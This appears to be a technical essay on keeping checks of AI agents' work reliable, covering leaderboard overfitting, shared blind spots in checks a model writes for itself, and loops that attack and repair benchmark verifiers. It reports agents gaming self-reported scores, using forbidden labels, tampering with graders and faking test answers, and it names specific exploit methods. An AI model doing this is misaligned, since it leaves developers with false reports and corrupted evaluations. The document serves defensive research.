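"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" tests its scoring rule, the Ladder, against a simple attack. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. With $n$ hidden answers and $k$ submissions, this can inflate the score on an ordinary leaderboard by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. The Ladder's error grows no faster than $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. With 4,000 hidden answers, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by ten and raises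 the second by about 11 percent.

A counting argument explains why coarse feedback helps. If the solver receives $k$ bits of feedback in all, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories, and each leads to a particular candidate. The hidden cases then need to be numerous enough to give a fair score to every candidate that could have arisen. For scores between 0 and 1, $N$ randomly chosen hidden cases and an accepted risk of error $\beta$, Gallego shows that the final candidate's measured score exceeds its true average by at most

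$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

Keeping $r$ down to 0.1 takes about 530 cases with ten rounds of one-bit feedback and a 5 percent risk. It takes about 67,000 cases when the feedback is as detailed as in Gallego's searches. The example search used three cases.

Experiments with agents are consistent with this. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets, scoring them on at least 5,000 hidden examples. The agents did as well when told only whether each attempt beat their best so far as when given the score, and their results on unused data stayed close to the measured ones. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on a full benchmark from 32 of its tasks, using results from only six models. Over 34 candidate methods, the error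 on those six models fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points, while the error on a seventh went from 3.90 to 4.00. Most suites of side-checks are much closer in size to six models than to 5,000 examples.

Reuse also leads to worse choices when the same data guide a search and then select the winner. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments with research agents in machine-learning competitions, where choosing final submissions by their true test scores would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gap came from agents gaming their self-reported scores.

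### Where the guarantees stop

These results assume that the solver learns about the hidden cases only through the feedback. An agent that can open files may also learn about them from the files. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing agents to raise their score on a public evaluation file that included the labels. All ten runs reached 100 percent on that file, but average accuracy on hidden data stayed near 81 percent. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score whatever it took. Of the 102 recorded improvements, 38 scored over 10 percent better on that data than on unused data.

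Using forbidden labels doesn't always make the result worse. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), agents that broke the rules by training on a labelled evaluation file scored between 0.79 and 0.83 on the hidden data, while the best agent that followed the rules scored 0.77. The rule-breaking agents did better because the file contained extra data from the same year as the hidden set. Broken rules and inflated scores therefore need separate checks.

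The theory also assumes that the hidden cases are a random sample of the inputs that matter, but people usually pick test cases by hand. Even with a perfect guarantee, a solution would be certain to perform equally well only on new cases from the same source.

Detailed reports weaken the Ladder's protection. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied benchmarks that score several criteria at once. On these, a submission can set a record under one weighting of the criteria without being the best overall, so many more submissions bring new information. The number of criteria needed to erase the Ladder's advantage grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Allouah and Duchi deliberately attacked four language model benchmarks, first with feedback only on overall records, then with feedback on every result that no earlier one had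 beaten on every criterion. On one benchmark, the share of attacks that produced a false winner was 0.8 percent with the first kind of feedback and 99.2 percent with the second. The paper leaves open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Still, a developer with several side-checks can keep the separate results private and give the solver only one combined verdict.

Teams of agents are harder to guard against because they can pool what each has learned. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A developer should therefore count attempts across the whole team.

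### Checks written by the solver's own model

A check can fail on its first use, even without a leak, if its author misunderstands the task the same way the solver does. Suppose a model writes both a function that merges intervals and a check on its coverage. The model wrongly treats the interval [3,3] as empty, although it contains one point, so the function drops such intervals and the check skips them. The two agree on every input, so running the check more often cannot expose the mistake.

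Asking the same model for several solutions and trusting the majority has the same weakness. If each of five programs independently had a 5 percent chance of being wrong on some input, three or more would be wrong about 0.1 percent of the time. But if the errors come from a misreading that all five share, all five are wrong 5 percent of the time, and voting doesn't reduce the error rate.

In their review of 83 studies, Mughal and Bilal argue that a check deserves only as much trust as the evidence behind its verdict. A separately developed program gives fairly independent support, a comparison among existing programs gives less, and agreement among programs written by one model gives the least. They argue for this ranking on conceptual grounds and give no measured error rates. They also found that researchers judge model-written checks mostly by how closely they resemble known ones, and less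 often by whether they catch planted faults. Judging by resemblance can easily miss a shared blind spot.

Shared blind spots could explain two results described earlier. The model that Xu and colleagues tested missed most of its own wrong olympiad solutions, and Zhong and colleagues' agents wrote worse checks after seeing faulty code. Neither result isolates the cause, since the olympiad errors may be hard for any model to find, and Zhong's agents were influenced by the code they saw, which need not have contained their own habitual mistakes. A direct test would compare how often several models miss errors in their own solutions and in one another's. Until someone runs this test on the models in question, it is safer to take checks from a person, a trusted older program or a different model, although two models trained on similar data may share some mistakes.

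### Rewarding what looks right

Training against a monitor can remove a shortcut or only hide it. If an honest solution and a shortcut the monitor doesn't recognise both pass the main verifier, they earn the same reward, so training strengthens whichever the model produces more often. On tasks the model rarely solves honestly, that is more likely to be the shortcut. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive. A check can also be gamed without any change to the model, when a search keeps whichever candidates or prompts a judge scores highest.

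*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system identified defects no more precisely than before.

### Do varied checks make honesty the easiest way to pass?

There is a good argument that these routes matter less as more checks are added. A genuine solution passes every sound check without extra work, while a degenerate one has to be adapted to each. With enough varied checks, doing the task should be easier than faking it.

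Gallego's results offer some support, since 37 of the 53 faster programs were also faster on the unseen configuration. On one task, the speedups on that configuration ranged from 4.8 to 27 times, even though the final test used different arithmetic. Bertran and colleagues provide more direct evidence that real solutions are simpler. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of an earlier agent's method in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text). The fresh agent nearly matched or beat the original result in 38 of 41 cases. When the original agent had exploited the validation data, the fresh agent fell short in all 38 cases, even with 128 tokens. It fell short in only 6 of the other 64.

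But some tricks are short too. Branching on one configuration value takes a single line, and code that interferes with the scorer can defeat any number of checks at once. So the argument holds only if no single trick gets past all the checks.

Trying to work out what its graders will reward helps a model with every check it can predict. Højmark and colleagues warn that training on a broader range of tasks may not remove this habit, since a model that predicts its grader correctly earns the same reward as one that does what its developers intended. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training makes the habit more likely to emerge. A toy model is weak evidence about real training, but this one shows that variety need not favour models that do what their developers intended.

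Two other conditions are that the checks rarely reject genuine work and that the solver can actually do the task, which becomes less likely as tasks get harder. Suppose every attempt passes the primary verifier and is either genuine or degenerate, and each side-check accepts all genuine attempts and catches half of the degenerate ones. In the middle column below, the checks miss independently of one another. In the last column, 1 percent of degenerate solutions instead pass every check, however many there are.

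| Share of attempts that are genuine | Checks needed for 95% of accepted solutions to be genuine | Highest possible genuine share with the 1% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 99% |
| 5% | 9 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 15 | 9% |

If the checks are independent, a task that is 500 times harder needs only three times as many checks. But if they share even a tiny blind spot, they work well on easy tasks and fail on hard ones, and adding more doesn't help. More checks also reject more genuine solutions. If each of 15 checks independently rejects 3 percent of them, together they reject 37 percent, which reduces the reward for genuine solutions on hard tasks, where they are already rare.

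The train puzzles fit both parts of this argument. Shortcuts became more common as the puzzles got harder, but they all relied on the same trick, so one well-chosen check was enough to keep it out of training.

Length can have the same effect as difficulty. If a model gets each part of a task right 99 percent of the time, independently, it completes a task with 10 parts correctly 90 percent of the time, one with 100 parts 37 percent of the time, and one with 500 parts less than 1 percent of the time. Long tasks also offer more places to check, and faking a large program should take more work than faking a small one. SpecBench found wider gaps on longer programs, which suggests that these advantages aren't enough to offset the effect of length. This is weak evidence, though, because honest mistakes widen the gap too.

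A developer can improve the odds by splitting a long task into parts that the model usually gets right and checking each part separately. Someone still has to check how the parts work together.

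## Attacking, repairing and replacing the checks

Checks need upkeep, because solvers learn to pass them and because the first version usually contains mistakes. The work can follow a cycle:

1. Separate the scorer from the solver's workspace.
2. Search for wrong solutions that pass.
3. Repair the checks so that they reject those solutions.
4. Confirm that genuine solutions still pass.
5. Return to step 2, until a search of a fixed size finds nothing.

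Separating the agent from the scorer comes first because repairs rarely last without it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent attack ten benchmarks, and it got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Another agent then patched the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but the attacker soon found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four already had better designs, such as strong isolation and fixed scoring rules, and three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10 percent on each. The other benchmarks had flaws that a patch to the code cannot fix, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

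### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Some precautions take little effort. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, copies its marking scheme into the workspace only after the agent has finished. It also stops any processes the agent left running and takes the grade directly from the grader's output, not from a file the agent could have changed.

Running the tests in a fresh environment is safer, but the tests still run the submitted code, which can falsify their report. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, therefore separate running the code from judging the result. For the interval task, a trusted grader would send the list [5,8],[1,2],[2,3] to a fresh environment that contains the submitted function. The environment would send back the function's output, and the grader would compare it with the expected answer, [1,3],[5,8], which it never sends to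 the environment. Code that took over the whole environment could send back anything, but only the right intervals would pass. Each test, or group of tests, gets its own copy of the environment, so code run for one cannot affect another.

Using coding agents, they converted 180 of 202 tasks from two public benchmarks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 per task. Before accepting a new scorer, they ran it on four kinds of submission:

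- the reference solution, which had to pass
- an unchanged workspace, which had to fail
- plausible wrong programs, which had to get the same verdict as from the original scorer
- attempts to tamper with the grading, which had to fail

The original scorers accepted 230 of the 429 tampering attempts. The new ones accepted none, but rejecting all of them was a condition for admission. A separate round of attacks is better evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 could read all the grading code but not the expected answers, and 42 of its 168 completed attempts passed without solving the task. None of the 42 exploited a flaw in the separation, and 33 exploited weak tests in the original tasks. For example, one task asks for the number of tokens in a dataset, but its test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in a file, so a file listing every number below ten million passed.

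The separation is also incomplete. Tasks with a speed target did not convert, and in 87 of the 112 tasks converted from one benchmark, the grader still relies on the environment's own report of whether old features work.

Copied answers also still pass. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which one agent worked out which telecom records belonged together, while another downloaded the hidden answers from a public website. Both got full marks from an isolated scorer.

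### A loop of attack and repair

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) automates steps 2 to 4 with three language-model agents. The *hacker* reads the verifier's code and tries to pass without doing the task. The *fixer* studies a successful attack and changes the verifier to block it. The *solver* attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds of attack. Fixers working on different tasks share repairs to code the tasks have in common.

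They first tried the loop on KernelBench, where the task is to write faster programs for graphics processors. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 133 attacks based on 15 publicly reported exploits. The original verifier accepted 62 percent of them and the final, repaired verifier accepted none. They ran this test on a single task because all the tasks in that part of the benchmark share a verifier. They also reused the same 133 programs for every version, so the result shows that the loop blocked known exploits, but not how an attacker would respond to the new verifier. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the success rate of known exploits fell from 50 percent to 39 percent.

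*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) describes the successor, which moves the verifier into a separate environment before the loop starts. The fixer can then also change which of the agent's files enter that environment. GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker OpenAI model, ran the loop for up to 15 rounds on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and stronger models then attacked the hardened verifiers. The table shows Claude Opus 5's success rates with three attempts per task.

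| Type of attempt | Original verifier | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with descriptions of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with sight of the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The researchers told the model to cheat in every attack, so these figures measure how easy cheating is, not how often the model would cheat unasked. Attacks without hints fell by 58 points, and separation accounts for about 40 of those points. Separation made little difference against attackers who could read the verifier, where almost all the improvement came from the loop.

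Repeating the cycle helps because each repair changes what the next attack has to exploit. On one task, an early attack replaced the tests. After the repair, the hacker replaced the function that compared results, and later it faked the answers to particular test cases. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks per task in advance and repaired each verifier once, with the same validation. When the hacker could see the verifier, its attacks succeeded 83.3 percent of the time after the single repair and 63.1 percent after the full loop. Part of the difference may be due to the loop's larger budget, since it cost about $1.45 per task and the single repair about $0.24. Later rounds also helped less, with the first two lowering this success rate by 19 points and the last five by 4.

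The remaining weaknesses were concentrated in particular tasks. If each attack had an independent 63.1 percent chance of success, three attempts would break 95 percent of tasks. Instead they broke 71.6 percent, and about 88 percent of the attempts on those tasks succeeded. A developer could therefore remove much of the remaining risk by retiring the tasks that nearly every attack still breaks. Some tasks can't be repaired. One asks the agent to erase a file so that nobody can recover it, but from inside the test environment this looks the same as ordinary deletion.

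### Why repairs need testing

A fixer can block an exploit with a repair that also rejects honest solutions. To save money in the June KernelBench experiment, the researchers checked repairs by replaying a reference solution instead of running a solver model. The reference happened not to use the standard method for loading custom code, so the fixers could block that method and still pass the check. The final verifier rejected every honest program by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, although the original had accepted 98 and 90 percent of them, respectively. One fixer had noticed the problem and corrected it, but later rounds copied the faulty repair back from other tasks. After the researchers showed a fixer one of the rejected programs, its correction raised acceptance to 98 and 92 percent, and the verifier still rejected every attack.

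A solver model reduces this danger but does not remove it. The June experiment on Terminal Bench used one, and the pass rate for honest attempts still fell from 76 to 65 percent. In one task about debugging a statistical model, a repair compared the program's calculations with a reference and so rejected legitimate changes to the method.

Testing a repair with a single honest attempt can easily miss a small loss of genuine approaches, and these losses add up. If a repair blocks 2 percent of the genuine approaches that still work, one attempt misses the fault 98 percent of the time. After ten such repairs, the verifier rejects about 18 percent of genuine approaches.

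The October loop puts each repair through three tests:

1. A reviewing model rejects changes that weaken the checks or alter what counts as completing the task.
2. The loop replays all the genuine solutions collected so far.
3. A new solver attempts the task without seeing the verifier or a reference solution. If it passes, its solution joins the collection.

On one task, the repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions but no longer copied a file that the new solver's program needed. The fixer added the file and kept the defence.

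Zeng and colleagues also ran the loop with parts of this validation removed and tested the results with Claude Opus 5.

| Validation of repairs | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks with sight of the verifier that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All three tests | 91.2% | 63.1% |
| No replay | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| No new solver | 91.5% | 73.2% |
| No review | 93.5% | 66.3% |
| None | 71.2% | 57.5% |

Without validation, the verifier blocked slightly more attacks but rejected many more honest attempts. Removing any one test lowered the honest pass rate by at most 4 points, while removing all three lowered it by 20, so the tests seem to overlap. Replay is probably the best one to start with, because it needs no model calls and removing it lowered the pass rate more than removing either of the others.

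### Can a weaker model defend against a stronger one?

Both studies suggest that it can, provided the weaker model has better information. The hacker in the loop reads the verifier's code, which an agent working on a task normally cannot do. When Zeng and colleagues removed that access, the finished verifiers were much weaker. Claude Opus 5's success rose from 12.1 to 25.8 percent without hints, and from 63.1 to 91.2 percent when it could see the verifier.

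In the KernelBench experiments, where the stronger model had the same information, GPT-5.6-Terra ran the loop on 53 tasks. Afterwards, attacks without hints almost never worked, which agrees with the June study, where none did. Attacks often worked when the attacker could see the verifier.

| Attacker | No hints, after the loop | Sight of the verifier, after separation | Sight of the verifier, after the loop |
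|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9% | 74.2% | 44.0% |

With three attempts per task, these attackers still broke 75 to 91 percent of the tasks. The repaired verifiers were therefore safe mainly while their code stayed secret. Secrecy is weak protection for a public benchmark, and for long training runs in which a model can learn about the verifier from its rewards.

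One reason is that the loop stops when its own hacker fails to find an exploit. On a task about averaging numbers, the loop made five repairs and stopped after three failed attacks. Claude Opus 5 then found another exploit, which did the work on a part of the computer that the timer did not measure. Three failures are weak evidence of safety, because a hacker that finds a remaining weakness in one attempt out of five will miss it three times in a row about half the time.

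A weaker model also can't validate repairs to tasks it can't solve. The October study included only Terminal Bench tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could solve, and the June study dropped 23 of its first 100 tasks for a similar reason. The excluded tasks are probably the hardest, where models tend to take the most shortcuts. For those tasks, a developer needs genuine solutions from people or a stronger model. The models in both studies are now out of date. Neither study trained a model on the repaired verifiers, so we don't know how much the repairs would reduce cheating during training.

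### Keeping the final checks useful

A developer should keep one set of checks whose results never influence the solver, the search or the repairs. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to improve other AI systems, gives the agents detailed validation results as they work. A separate service then runs the final test only once and returns nothing to them. Repairs also need a reserved set of attacks, preferably ones produced by a different model, because blocking an attack the fixer has studied is weak evidence that the repair will block others.

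Any other hidden set needs a limit on how often anyone can query it, because even bare scores leak information. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a competition whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. Making the feedback less detailed is not enough, since the attacks by Allouah and Duchi still produced a false winner in 49 percent of trials on average with the coarser feedback. But those attacks used thousands of submissions, so a limit of a few dozen would have prevented them.

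A hidden case is exposed once somebody publishes it, the solver can open it, or a developer uses its result to change the solver. The developer should then move it to the visible tests and replace it with a new hidden case. In the attacks by Houlamy and colleagues, 12 of the 64 passes at either level of access to the grading code relied on answers that were already public. For the interval task, new random lists are easy to generate, but if the generator never puts one interval inside another, changing the seed will not make it do so. Running the old and new cases on the same solutions shows whether a change in the score comes from the solver or from harder cases.

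It is also useful to track the gap between visible and held-out scores. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, publishes a validation set with the same structure as its hidden test set, which makes the two scores easier to compare. A gap that grows over time is more informative than a constant one, which may only mean that one set is harder. Small changes can be chance. With 100 randomly chosen cases in each set, and pass rates of 90 and 80 percent, the standard error of the gap is

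$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{100}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}} = 0.05.$$

The 10-point gap is therefore only twice its standard error, and a change of 3 or 4 points between months means very little.

When checks disagree about a solution, a more expensive reviewer should look at it. That could be a language-model judge like the one that worked well on EvilGenie's short programs, followed by a person if doubt remains. CAISI, NIST's AI centre, uses several models to review agent transcripts. It found that disagreements between the models often pointed to unclear rules, and that the models became more reliable when they also received the intended solution. A disagreement between checks may therefore mean the task statement needs correcting.

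### Spending a review budget

Suppose 1,000 solutions have passed the primary verifier and 50 of them are degenerate. A side-check costs $0.20 per solution, catches 60 percent of degenerate solutions and wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine ones. A close review by an expert costs $20 and, for simplicity, is always right. The developer has $2,000 and considers three plans:

- *Sample only*: an expert reviews 100 solutions picked at random.
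- *Check only*: the side-check runs on everything, and the developer discards whatever it flags.
- *Both*: the side-check runs on everything, an expert reviews whatever it flags, and the rest of the money pays for reviews of randomly chosen solutions that it did not flag.

The table also shows what happens if all 50 degenerate solutions use a new trick that the side-check cannot detect.

| Plan | Cost | Degenerate solutions removed | Removed if all use the new trick | Genuine solutions lost |
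|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only | $2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Check only | $200 | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| Both | $2,000 | 31 | about 4 | 0 |

Under the combined plan, the side-check flags 49 solutions, 30 of them degenerate. A flagged solution therefore has a 61 percent chance of being degenerate, compared with 5 percent for a random solution. Reviewing all 49 leaves enough money to review 41 unflagged solutions. Those reviews remove only about one more degenerate solution, but they are the only part of the plan that can reveal what the side-check misses. If all 41 are genuine, as many as 7 percent of the unflagged solutions could still be degenerate, at 95 percent confidence.

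The random reviews matter most if the new trick appears. The side-check then flags only the 19 genuine solutions, which leaves money for 71 random reviews. These have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one example of the trick. The developer can then write a check for the trick and run it on all 1,000 solutions for roughly another $200. With the check-only plan, the developer would see somewhat fewer flags than usual and might conclude the solutions had improved.
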